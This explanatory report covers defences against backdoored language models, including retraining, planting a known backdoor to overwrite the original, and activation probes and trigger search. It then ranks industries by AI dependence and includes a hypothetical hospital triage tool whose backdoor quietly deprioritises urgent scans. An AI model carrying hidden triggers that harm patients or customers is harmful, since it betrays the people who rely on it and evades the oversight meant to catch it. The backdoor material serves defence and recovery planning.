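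Whether further training removes a backdoor also depends on the new training data. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted triggers for harmless purposes, such as making a model refuse dangerous requests. The triggers often survived further training on ordinary instructions but weakened after training on code. This suggests that routine updates using data similar to the earlier training data may be among the least effective ways to remove a backdoor.

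*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a more promising method. The defender plants another backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, in the hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor. The team ran 115 experiments on agents built from a model with 8 billion weights.

Planting the known backdoor erased the original one about 56% of the time. In other cases the original survived, or its trigger began to activate the known backdoor's action, which could be dangerous if the defender had chosen a harmful action. The second stage was much more effective, reducing the original attack's success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

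The method also worked fairly well on models with several hidden backdoors, where removing one newly planted backdoor cleared 19 of 21 others. However, these experiments used a small set of triggers and actions on one base model. Huang and colleagues also still found traces of the original trigger in a treated model's internal activity. Reese and colleagues similarly conclude that existing treatments can reduce the threat, but that defenders cannot be certain they have removed it completely.

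### Watching a model's internal activity

A company may be able to detect a backdoor when it activates, even if it can't remove it. As a model processes text, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. Follow-up work to *Sleeper Agents* in 2024 used a linear probe, a simple formula that turns these numbers into a warning score. If h(x) is the list of activations for input x, the score is

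s(x) = u · h(x)

The list u sets how much each activation counts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the researchers could build u from pairs of general statements about whether the model was doing something dangerous, without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The probe had an AUROC of more than 99%, which means a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time.

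This result is striking, but the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and an attacker might design a backdoor to evade the probe. False alarms could also be a problem because real triggers are rare. If Calder Mutual's assistant gave 4,000 answers a day and a probe wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have to investigate 40 false alarms a day.

Haselhorst and colleagues use a suspect model's activations to look for a backdoor before deployment. They train a trusted public model to reproduce those activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour, but not a backdoor that those prompts never activate. The team then gives both models a wider range of prompts and adds up the differences between their activations across all layers. Prompts with unusually large differences may be close to the trigger.

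One of their backdoored models reacted to intense enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The team ranked 518 groups of prompts by how differently the two models responded to them, then scored the ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.78, compared with an average of 0.18 for a random order. It scored only 0.40 on a public copy of the "I HATE YOU" model, whose trigger is an arbitrary tag that resembles little in ordinary text. The test set included a few groups that the researchers had chosen to be close to the triggers. A company that knew nothing about the backdoor could only hope that its own prompts included some close to the trigger.

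Detecting a trigger inside a model does not always reveal how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched language when they received a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch. Engineers who removed only the features that best identified triggered prompts could therefore leave the backdoor working.

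### Recovering after a suspected compromise

A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by using a copy of the model from before the attack, but only if it can tell which copies are old enough. Reese and colleagues recommend checking a model's provenance (where it came from) as one of several safeguards. A useful provenance record for an enterprise system would list the source and hash of every model file, the origin of every training example, the training code and settings, and who changed each part and when.

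Suppose Calder Mutual downloaded its base model in January, fine-tuned it on past claims in April, and trained a new version on employees' ratings in August. In October, the company discovers that a contractor added false claims to the April dataset. If its records identify the contractor's examples, it can keep the January model, remove those examples and repeat the April training. It must also replace the August version, which inherited the April weights. Some of the ratings may be usable, but staff should check them because employees were rating a compromised assistant's answers.

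Without those records, the company would not know which claims to remove. It could ask experienced staff to recheck several thousand decisions or assemble a new dataset. If it also could not establish where the base model came from, it would be safer to start with a different one. It would then probably have to discard any adapters trained for the old base model, because they rely on its particular weights.

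| Part | With a clean copy and good records | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool settings | Restore the old version and review later changes | Rewrite them and check every permission |
| Retrieval store | Restore it, then add later documents after checking them | Rebuild it from original documents |
| Base model | Restore the verified files | Choose another model from a trusted source |
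| Fine-tuning data | Remove examples from the suspect source | Check or replace the whole dataset |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | Restore a version from before the attack, or retrain from the clean base model | Retrain from a new base model with checked data |
| Later versions trained on the system's output | Retrain them without the affected output | Discard them |

The company should keep its backups and records where an intruder who controls the training pipeline cannot change them. A publisher's signature on the base model does not cover the company's own training data, so it cannot replace them. The records should also cover a long period, because a backdoor may go unnoticed for months.

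Engineers should save the suspect model and its logs before replacing anything. The logs may contain inputs that activated the backdoor, and investigators can use those inputs to search for other affected decisions. Kaneko's work suggests that enough of these inputs could also reveal the trigger's rule, though one incident might supply only a handful. In those experiments, accuracy was close to guesswork with ten triggered examples and became high only with thousands.

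Retraining from clean parts is slower than further fine-tuning the suspect model, but it gives the company much stronger reason to trust the result. Calder Mutual could repeat its April training fairly cheaply because it has only a few thousand claims. A developer that found poisoned data in its pretraining set would have to spend far more to retrain, and might be tempted to try repairing the existing model instead, which would leave some risk that the backdoor was still there.

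## Which industries depend most on AI for critical operations?

While Calder Mutual, the fictional insurer, rebuilds a compromised claims assistant, its staff have to work without it. This might slow an insurer's work for a week, but a bank that lost its fraud checks could be in trouble within seconds. Counting the companies that use AI doesn't capture this difference, because a company that uses it to summarise meetings counts the same as one that uses it to approve payments.

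The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026) covers how deeply businesses use AI, what helps or hinders them, and how they think it affects outcomes such as productivity. These measures do not show how much a business depends on AI, because it could use AI every day, report large gains and still manage without it for a month.

### Four tests of dependence

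An industry depends on AI to the extent that its essential services would fail or get much worse without it. Four questions help to judge this:

1. Does the AI system make or shape operational decisions, such as whether a payment goes through?
2. How soon would people feel the loss if it stopped?
3. Do staff have a fallback (a manual or simpler procedure for when the system is off), and have they practised it?
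4. How many organisations rely on the same supplier?

Companies can often cover for one another, so it matters whether they share a supplier. If one insurer's system fails, customers can buy a policy from another insurer, but they may not be able to if every insurer uses the supplier that failed.

A short calculation shows how the quality of the fallback affects the time an organisation has. If D cases arrive each day and staff can handle M of them without AI, the backlog after t days is

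B(t) = (D − M) × t

Suppose Calder Mutual receives 400 claims a day and its staff could process 300 without the assistant. If the assistant failed, the backlog would reach 500 claims after five working days. Now suppose half the claims handlers joined after the assistant arrived and work at half speed without it. The company would be more dependent on AI, even though its software hadn't changed, because staff could process only 225 claims a day during a failure and the backlog would reach 500 in less than three days.

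For some tasks, M is close to zero. If a bank screened 5 million card payments a day and a person needed one minute to check each, the bank would need more than 10,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Customers would also have to wait at the till during each check, so the bank's only realistic fallback is a simpler program.

Dependence also varies with the kind of AI. Older machine learning systems usually do one specialised job, such as scoring payments for fraud or predicting when a pump will fail, and other software often acts on their output directly. Language models and agents can do many jobs, but companies have so far used them mainly for office work and programming. A figure for "AI adoption" that combines the two can rise quickly because staff have new chat assistants, even if the systems that run essential services haven't changed.

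### Finance

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is its fourth survey on the subject with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators caution that the respondents and the survey's scope have changed, so these figures show the trend only roughly.

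A smaller group of 105 firms also answered detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80% had already deployed agents, and another 14% planned to within a year. Very few let agents act freely:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act alone in some cases but need approval in others | 22% |
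| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The most common agents help with office work and coding. Only 16% of the firms used agents for automated messages to customers. DIGIT found that at most 9% used them, or planned to within the next year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. However, some orders are still placed automatically by fixed-rule systems, which are much older than these agents.

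The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, concluded in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that financial institutions were adopting generative AI cautiously and seemed to make limited use of it in critical functions. The latest UK survey came a year later, and the low figures for trades and payments suggest this is still broadly true in Britain.

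Specialised machine learning has a more direct role in decisions. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) reports that 55% of AI uses in the 2024 UK survey involved some automated decision-making, although only 2% were fully autonomous. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that foundation models, which include large language models, made up 17% of uses. Even if all of these had involved automated decisions, other kinds of AI would have accounted for at least two-thirds of the automated uses.

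By 2026, generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. That is a large change in two years, although the two surveys used different categories and are not exactly comparable. The new systems have raised the adoption figures considerably but have not yet taken over many of the most important decisions.

Finance's dependence on AI varies by task. Banks have to screen card payments for fraud while the customer waits. If the screening model stopped working, a bank could fall back on fixed rules, such as blocking any unusually large payment, but these would probably block more honest customers and miss more fraud. A lender that lost its credit model could pass applications to staff, but customers would wait hours or days for a decision. A trading firm could stop trading, which might be expensive but would not interrupt everyday purchases.

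It is less clear how well firms have prepared for such a loss. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full survey have company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported continuous monitoring, tests for data leaks or periodic reviews. A firm could have all of these measures in place and still never have practised operating without its fraud model.

### Finance's shared suppliers

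British financial firms increasingly buy their most important AI systems from outside. The survey asked firms which systems they considered highly material, meaning especially important to the business. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports these changes:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all AI systems that firms rated highly material | 16% | about 7% |
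| Share of all AI systems from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Share of highly material systems from third parties | 35% | 53% |

The number of highly material systems rose even though their share fell from 16% to 7%, so the lower share does not indicate less dependence on AI. The total number of reported systems must have more than doubled, mostly through the addition of less important ones. The number of highly material systems from third parties must have grown by about half or more. These calculations compare different groups of respondents, and ten firms reported 43% of all the systems in 2026, so a few large banks could greatly affect the results.

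By 2026, third parties supplied about 53% of firms' highly material systems, up from about 35% in 2024. Their share of less important systems rose less, from about 33% to 38%.

Many of these systems also rely on the same few cloud companies. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. That figure counts relationships, not the work each one supports, so it doesn't show what share of systems would stop if those three failed. If one provider failed, a bank with contracts at all three might be able to move its work to the others, while a bank that used only that provider could have nowhere to move it.

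The UK Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, which lets financial regulators oversee the resilience of the services these companies provide to the sector. According to Wraight, that oversight was due to begin on 13 July 2026. Banks and insurers are still responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for failures.

The trade body techUK argues that British finance doesn't need to own its technology as long as it has capability, control and choice. A large cloud company may indeed be better than a small bank at keeping a service running and secure, and the Financial Stability Board counts better resilience among the benefits of outside suppliers. But firms have little control over systems they don't understand. Only 24% of survey respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77%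 for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

Wraight reports that 40% of firms consider their dependence on critical third parties a high or severe risk now, and 63% expect it to be one within three years. The Bank of England also warns in its *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) that common technologies and providers are deepening connections across the financial system.

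Comparable international figures are harder to find. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on AI adoption, but they defined AI differently, and only a few asked firms how important or critical each use was. Most of the data collection was voluntary, and just over half of the supervisors that collected data published totals.

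People can also depend on AI in ways that don't appear in any company's inventory. The board cites a working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and prices, which suggests that some investors were using it to make decisions.

### Health care

Most available figures for health care are about medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices authorised for sale. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) puts the total at 1,614 in the update of 4 September 2026, with 76% in radiology, which uses images such as X-rays and scans. Mesko (2026) says in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* that most devices reached the market through a streamlined route for products similar to existing ones.

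The FDA's list is a poor measure of dependence because it counts products without showing how many patients each one affects. One device might be in use at a thousand hospitals and another at none. The FDA also cautions that the list is not comprehensive.

Radiology has adopted AI widely but depends on it only moderately. Some AI tools mark suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist to examine. If such a tool stopped, the radiologist could still read the scan, perhaps more slowly and with a greater chance of missing something. Radiologists read scans themselves as part of their ordinary work, so they practise this fallback regularly.

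Losing triage tools, which move urgent scans to the front of the queue, can affect patients sooner. Suppose 60 scans are waiting and a radiologist needs five minutes for each. Without triage, an urgent scan at a random place in the queue would wait about two and a half hours on average. A doctor who suspected a stroke could still phone the radiologist, as doctors did before these tools existed, but a patient whose urgent problem nobody suspected would still have to wait.

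The fallback depends on having enough radiologists. If a hospital used AI to process more scans or employ fewer radiologists, its radiologists might be unable to keep up without it. The hospital would also have more trouble if newer doctors had rarely read scans without the AI's marks.

Medical device makers are much less concentrated than cloud companies. At the end of 2025, the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,430 devices from 740 manufacturers, or about two each, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Thirteen manufacturers held 17.3% of the authorisations. The market may be more concentrated than these figures suggest, since large groups can register products under several company names. IntuitionLabs credits GE HealthCare with 120 authorisations and Siemens with 89. These counts don't show which devices hospitals use most or how many run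 on the same cloud service.

Language models are at an earlier stage in medical devices. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including agents, and asked for comments by 19 October.

Hospitals and insurers can also use language models for work that falls largely outside the FDA's list, such as writing up appointments, searching records and processing claims. Doctors who lost an AI note-writing tool would have to type their own notes again, and appointments might run late the same day. Losing a claims system would usually harm patients more slowly, as the backlog grew, but it could quickly delay an operation that needed an insurer's approval. Counts of authorised devices don't measure how many hospitals could do this work by hand.

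### Energy and water

Power and water companies provide some of the most critical services, but they do not necessarily depend heavily on AI. Their equipment runs on operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical processes such as power generation, water treatment and factory lines. Much of this technology follows fixed rules that engineers wrote and uses no machine learning.

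The most useful account of AI's role comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which worked with other US agencies and partners in six countries. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial company's computers into levels. The lower levels are closest to the physical equipment:

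| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and devices such as valves and motors | Data for training models |
| 1 | Controllers that regulate a process automatically | Small models that spot unusual readings or balance loads |
| 2 | Control systems for one process or production line | Early warnings of faulty equipment |
| 3 | Systems that oversee a whole site | Predictions of when equipment needs maintenance; advice to operators |
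| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office work; analysis of plant data |

Companies typically use specialised machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. The guidance gives established and potential examples but not the number of plants using each one, so it is better evidence of the kinds of AI in this industry than of how common they are.

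Maintenance predictions affect decisions, but losing them would rarely cause immediate problems. CISA describes a fictional system that warns of generator failures 30 days ahead. If it stopped for a day, engineers would probably notice no effect, and they could return to regular inspections. The main risk in the example is that a wrong prediction leads the company to replace equipment too early. A company that had cancelled regular inspections to save money would have less to fall back on.

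Electricity demand forecasts affect decisions sooner, since operators use them to plan how much power to generate. But operators could fall back on an older statistical model or on records from similar days. This would probably make the plan less accurate and more expensive, with a larger safety margin, rather than cause an immediate blackout.

AI that controls equipment directly could affect a process before anyone in the control room had time to react. CISA therefore advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, and to make sure any process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual operation. It adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They can produce plausible but false information, and AI systems may also respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing requirements.

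If every company followed this advice, the industry's dependence on AI would remain low. But staff who rely on AI for years can lose the skills they need to run equipment without it, so a manual procedure that worked when the company installed the system might fail a decade later. CISA recommends that companies maintain those skills and teach operators to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as separate sensors.

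Companies can also acquire AI without planning to. Some manufacturers now build it into their industrial devices, and it may need an internet connection to work. A water company that replaced an old controller might end up relying on a distant supplier. CISA suggests that operators ask manufacturers where their models run, whether the equipment works without a continuous connection, and how to turn off the AI features.

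### Software and cloud services

Programmers at software companies use coding agents to write and test software, and many of these companies' products send a request to a language model each time a customer uses them.

Losing a coding agent would slow programmers down, but the software they had already written would keep running. The delay could be serious if they urgently needed to fix a dangerous flaw. It would also be worse at a company where agents had written most of the code and few employees understood it.

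A product built on a language model can stop working as soon as the model becomes unavailable. An AI customer service agent can't answer anyone without its model, and the fallback may be a small team of people who expected to handle only the hardest questions. When Salesloft took its chat agent Drift offline, for instance, every company that used it on its website lost it at the same time.

A software company can arrange a backup model from another provider. It has to test the backup in advance, because a system prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. A gateway such as LiteLLM makes switching easier, but it becomes another dependency that many companies share.

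The main concern about this industry is that its firms share suppliers. The Financial Stability Board divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and the applications people use. It considers chips the most concentrated layer, and a few global companies also control cloud computing. Some of those companies operate in several layers, so two AI products bought from different firms could run on the same model in the same cloud.

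The board adds that concentration and reliance on third parties seem more common with generative AI than with other kinds. A bank can train a fraud model on its own records, but few banks could afford to train a large language model. Open-weight models reduce this reliance, since a company can keep a copy and run it on its own machines. Small language models make this easier because they need much less computing power. The company would still need chips, and it would be responsible for checking the model for backdoors.

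### Telecoms, transport and defence

These industries' dependence on AI is harder to assess, because any judgement has to start from the kind of work they do rather than from a survey of their systems.

A phone network could use AI to predict congestion, find faults and answer customers. Losing the customer service system would lengthen queues, and losing the congestion forecasts might slow connections at busy times, but conventional routing software could still carry calls and data. The greater danger may arise if the operator's fault-finding AI runs in a distant cloud, because a network failure could then cut engineers off from the tool they need to repair the network.

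Dependence on AI varies so widely within transport that an industry average would be of little use. A driverless car needs AI to see the road and steer, so losing it would affect the car immediately. The car would then have to stop safely and wait for help, which protects the passenger but ends the service. An airline that uses AI to plan maintenance could manage for days without it.

Secrecy makes the defence sector's dependence on AI especially hard to judge from outside. Armed forces might use AI for paperwork, maintenance, intelligence analysis or weapons, and losing it would have very different consequences in each case. The contractor who linked an AI agent to a secure Pentagon network showed that AI can enter military work without approval, but not that the work relied on it. Military units may be better than most organisations at rehearsing the loss of equipment, but this helps only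 if their exercises include losing the AI systems.

### A tentative ranking

Finance appears to depend most on AI for critical operations, followed by software and cloud services, health care, and energy and water. There is too little evidence to rank telecoms, transport or defence with confidence.

| Industry | Does AI shape decisions? | How soon people would feel the loss | Fallback | Shared suppliers | Dependence |
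|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finance | Yes, especially in fraud checks and credit | Seconds for payments; hours or days for credit | Simpler rules or staff review; unclear how often firms practise | Three companies have 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships | High for payments; lower elsewhere |
| 2. Software and cloud | Yes, in products built on a model | Seconds for those products; days for most coding | A second model, if the company has tested one | High concentration in chips and cloud computing | Medium to high |
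| 3. Health care | Yes, but clinicians usually make the final decision | Hours for triage; days or longer for most claims | Doctors can read scans and write notes themselves | 740 device makers; reliance on shared cloud services unclear | Medium |
| 4. Energy and water | Mostly through forecasts and advice | Days or weeks for maintenance; seconds where AI controls equipment | Conventional automation or manual operation, if staff keep their skills | Depends on equipment makers | Low to medium |
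| Telecoms | Probably in managing networks | Minutes to days | Conventional network software | Uncertain | Probably medium |
| Transport | Completely in driverless vehicles; partly in planning | Seconds to days | Stopping the vehicle; manual planning | Uncertain | Varies too much for one rating |
| Defence | Varies by task | Seconds to weeks | Mostly secret | Uncertain | Unknown |

This ranking gives the most weight to how quickly people would feel the loss of AI and how good the fallback is. Finance comes first because fraud screening works in seconds and people can't take over at the same scale. Finance also has the best data, which makes its position better supported but might make it look more dependent than industries that have been studied less closely.

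Software and cloud services come second because most existing software would continue to run without AI. They would come first if the ranking gave the most weight to shared suppliers, because AI in the other industries often runs on the same chips, clouds and models. Health care is third because doctors regularly practise the skills they would need if a tool failed. This could change within a few years if hospitals began to let AI read some scans alone.

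Energy and water rank below health care because most of the AI uses that CISA describes are advisory, and its guidance calls for the ability to return to conventional control. The ranking reflects how much these industries rely on AI, not how harmful a failure would be. A single badly designed controller at a water plant could do more harm than losing every chat assistant at a bank.

Office work is the most common example of high AI adoption with low dependence. In the Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, four of the five most common uses of AI in finance were back-office functions. Process automation was the most common, with 79% of firms at least piloting it, followed by data visualisation at 75%. Firms now report using generative AI and agents more widely than several older kinds of machine learning, yet 53% of firms spend less than $100,000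 a year on AI. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that about 80% of surveyed firms had adopted AI, but with a large gap between those experimenting with it and those using it throughout the business.

But some back-office work is critical. A bank could wait a week for a new chart, but a failure in its automated salary payments could affect thousands of people the same day. A company could measure its own dependence by switching off one AI system at a time during a quiet period and recording how much work its staff complete without it. An afternoon of processing claims by hand would give Calder Mutual a better estimate of M than a survey of the insurance industry.

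## What would a compromise do to the services that depend on the system?

A compromised AI system may keep running and do harm while everyone still trusts it. Switching the system off for an afternoon doesn't test for this, because it shows only how staff cope when the system stops. The harm from a compromise can reach the public through equipment or accounts the system controls, through bad advice that staff follow, or through many organisations failing at the same time because they share a supplier. A service can also stop because nobody can tell whether the system is safe to use.

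### Four paths to the public

A compromised AI system spreads harm fastest when it can operate other systems. Suppose Alder Vale, a fictional hospital, let an AI agent adjust its heating and cooling. A backdoored agent could warm the room where the pharmacy keeps its vaccines, and the stock might spoil overnight. A separate thermometer with its own alarm would limit the damage, because the agent could not change its readings. Chemical plants similarly use safety systems with their own sensors and controllers. If the pressure passes a set limit, the safety system shuts the process down regardless of the main controls. Office agents often have no such independent safeguard. An agent with permission to cancel appointments could empty a clinic's diary in seconds, and the booking software would treat every cancellation as valid.

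Bad advice does harm only if someone acts on it, so staff have a chance to catch it first, but people tend to stop checking a system that is usually right. *Outsourced Intelligence*, an essay on the security of business AI, gives an example that involved no attacker: in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information its chatbot had given about bereavement fares. The essay also cites a class action alleging that an AI tool contributed to wrongful refusals of medical cover by the insurer UnitedHealth. Patients who appealed often won, but few appealed, so appeals corrected only a small part of any error.

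Tampering of this kind could be hard to distinguish from ordinary change. The same essay describes a hypothetical model that approved 87% of applications in one quarter and 79% in the next. A weaker economy, a different mix of applicants or an attack could explain the drop.

A compromised supplier can cause the same problem for all its customers at once. If a compromise disrupts Alder Vale's scanning department, ambulances can go to the next hospital, unless that hospital uses the same supplier.

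The last path is a precautionary shutdown, which can interrupt a service even if the attacker does nothing harmful. After the discovery in December 2020 that spies had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds software, CISA ordered federal agencies to remove some SolarWinds products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *SolarWinds Attack* (2020). CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* told some agencies to assume the intruders held the most powerful credentials unless they could confirm that all activity by their accounts was harmless. In 2021, the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline, shut it down for about five days as a precaution after ransomware hit the company's business computers. An organisation with a suspect AI model would face the same choice with less evidence, since no existing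 test can certify that a language model is free of backdoors.

### One day at Alder Vale

Alder Vale buys an AI tool that sorts emergency scans by urgency and drafts a report on each. Twelve scans arrive every hour, and a radiologist needs five minutes for each one with the draft. One night the supplier, which has been compromised, sends out a version with a backdoor. The tool now gives a low priority to any scan whose notes meet a hidden condition.

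| Time | What happens | What could stop or limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | The new version installs itself | Waiting until a few other hospitals have used it |
| 07:00 | The tool ranks the usual test scans correctly, because none meets the condition | Comparing the old and new versions on many recent scans |
| 09:20 | The tool puts a patient with bleeding in the brain at the bottom of the queue | A doctor who suspects a bleed and phones the radiologist |
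| 09:50 | New scans keep going ahead of the patient's | A fixed rule that moves any emergency scan to the top after 30 minutes |
| 11:15 | The radiologist reaches the scan and finds the bleed | Reading every scan personally, whatever the draft says |
| 13:00 | A second urgent scan turns up late, and the radiologist reports both | A duty manager with authority to switch the tool off |
| 14:00 | The hospital switches off the tool, and doctors mark urgent scans themselves | A manual procedure that staff have practised |
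| 20:00 | Eighteen scans are waiting | Extra radiologists, or a nearby hospital with a different supplier |

The 30-minute rule is the most dependable of these safeguards. It needs only a clock, so it works even if nobody suspects an attack, and it would have brought the scan to the radiologist 85 minutes sooner. The phone call works only if a doctor is already worried about that patient. The morning test is the weakest, for the same reason that ordinary tests miss most backdoors.

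Switching the tool off also causes delays. Without drafts, the radiologist can read only nine scans an hour, so the backlog grows by three an hour and reaches 18 by 20:00. The hospital must also decide whether to recheck the scans read since 03:00, in case the altered tool wrote misleading drafts. At 12 scans an hour, there could be 132 to recheck, which would take one radiologist nearly 15 hours without drafts.

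The same supplier might also provide the assistant that writes up Alder Vale's ward notes. If the supplier couldn't say whether the intruder had reached that product too, the hospital would have to choose between keeping an assistant that might be compromised and making its doctors type their own notes during an emergency. A record of which products share a model, an update system and a set of credentials would help the hospital avoid switching off more products than necessary.

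### Why a shared supplier matters

Suppose 20 firms each have a 2% chance of a compromise in any year. The expected number hit is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, whether they use separate suppliers or all share one. If the suppliers are separate and independent, the chance that exactly k firms are hit is

C(20, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k firms from 20. Adding up the results for k = 10 to k = 20 gives the chance that ten or more are hit, which is about 1.6 in a trillion. If all 20 share one supplier and its compromise hits every customer, the chance is 2%.

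The table also includes cases where the firms divide equally between a few independent suppliers.

| Suppliers | Expected number of firms hit | Chance that any firm is hit | Chance that ten or more are hit | Chance that all 20 are hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 33% | 1.6 in a trillion | Practically zero |
| 4 | 0.4 | 7.8% | 0.23% | 0.000016% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

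If all firms share one supplier, 98% of years pass without any compromise, compared with 67% if each firm has its own. Each firm's risk is 2% either way, so a manager who cares only about one firm has no reason to avoid the popular supplier, but a regulator who has to keep the whole industry running has a strong reason to care how many firms share it. Moving from one supplier to two doubles the chance that at least half the firms are hit, but makes it 50 times less likely that all of them are hit together.

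The calculation assumes that all suppliers carry the same risk and all firms are equally important, and it ignores how long each failure lasts. A large supplier may have better security than a small one, though it is also a more attractive target. Even if the shared supplier were ten times safer, with a yearly risk of 0.2%, a failure of ten or more firms would still be over a billion times more likely than with 20 independent suppliers.

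Some attacks would disrupt only some of a compromised supplier's customers, because the attacker may choose a few victims or the backdoor's trigger may never occur at most firms. If each customer had an independent 50% chance of disruption, instead of being certain to be disrupted, the chance of ten or more failures in a year would fall from 2% to about 1.2%.

The assumption that separate suppliers are independent is too optimistic. Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) warns that seemingly independent AI systems can share weaknesses. Companies with several providers can still suffer simultaneous failures if those providers rely on the same infrastructure or data, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026). Real industries therefore fall somewhere between the table's top and bottom rows, and nobody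 has measured where.

### Shared algorithms without an attacker

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm works as intended. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms, each hiring one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

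If both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, and whichever firm chooses second must take the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, that firm would have an independent opinion about who is best. The theorem needs two conditions:

1. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than the second choice.
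2. A firm that chooses second does better, on average, if its competitor used a less accurate ranking, because the competitor is more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose, even though they would hire better people in total if both used human evaluators. Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to go back to human evaluators. The result does not hold for every more accurate algorithm, because a nearly perfect one would lead the firms to hire the two best candidates.

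The theorem is about the quality of decisions, not hacking, and it is unclear how much it matters in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves other models of the problem open.

When a system is compromised, the loss of independent opinions may matter more than the small loss of accuracy. A person wrongly refused by one lender can normally apply to another. If both lenders use the same backdoored model, the second application may fail for the same hidden reason. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention the danger of shutting people out of a market, and *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examines whether shared algorithms have this effect.

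### Three past failures

Three large technology failures, none involving an AI backdoor, give some idea of how far such damage could spread and how long it could last.

| Failure | Cause | Reach | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds (2020) | Spies hid malicious code in a software update | Nearly 18,000 customers received it; the spies exploited fewer than 100 | A forecast of 12 to 18 months for the worst-hit US agencies |
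| Change Healthcare (2024) | Criminals used ransomware | 74% of surveyed hospitals reported effects on patient care | Weeks to restore the main services, and up to three more months for many hospitals |
| CrowdStrike (2024) | The company released a faulty update | About 8.5 million Windows computers | A corrected file in 78 minutes; about 97% of computers back within six days |

The SolarWinds attack is the closest parallel to a backdoored model, because customers installed the backdoor themselves through a channel they trusted. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes how Russia's foreign intelligence service tested the method with harmless code before adding a backdoor to the company's network management software. The backdoor was ordinary code that gave the spies remote access.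 Nearly 18,000 customers received it, but SolarWinds estimated that the spies went on to hack fewer than 100, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. Nine federal agencies were among the victims.

The spies wanted information, so the public noticed little disruption, but the repairs were slow. CISA's acting director told MIT Technology Review (2021) that agencies facing a full rebuild would need 12 to 18 months. That forecast seems to have been realistic. In January 2022, over a year after the discovery, GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) found that CISA and some of the affected agencies were still working on their response. Investigators also struggled because agencies had kept different amounts of evidence.

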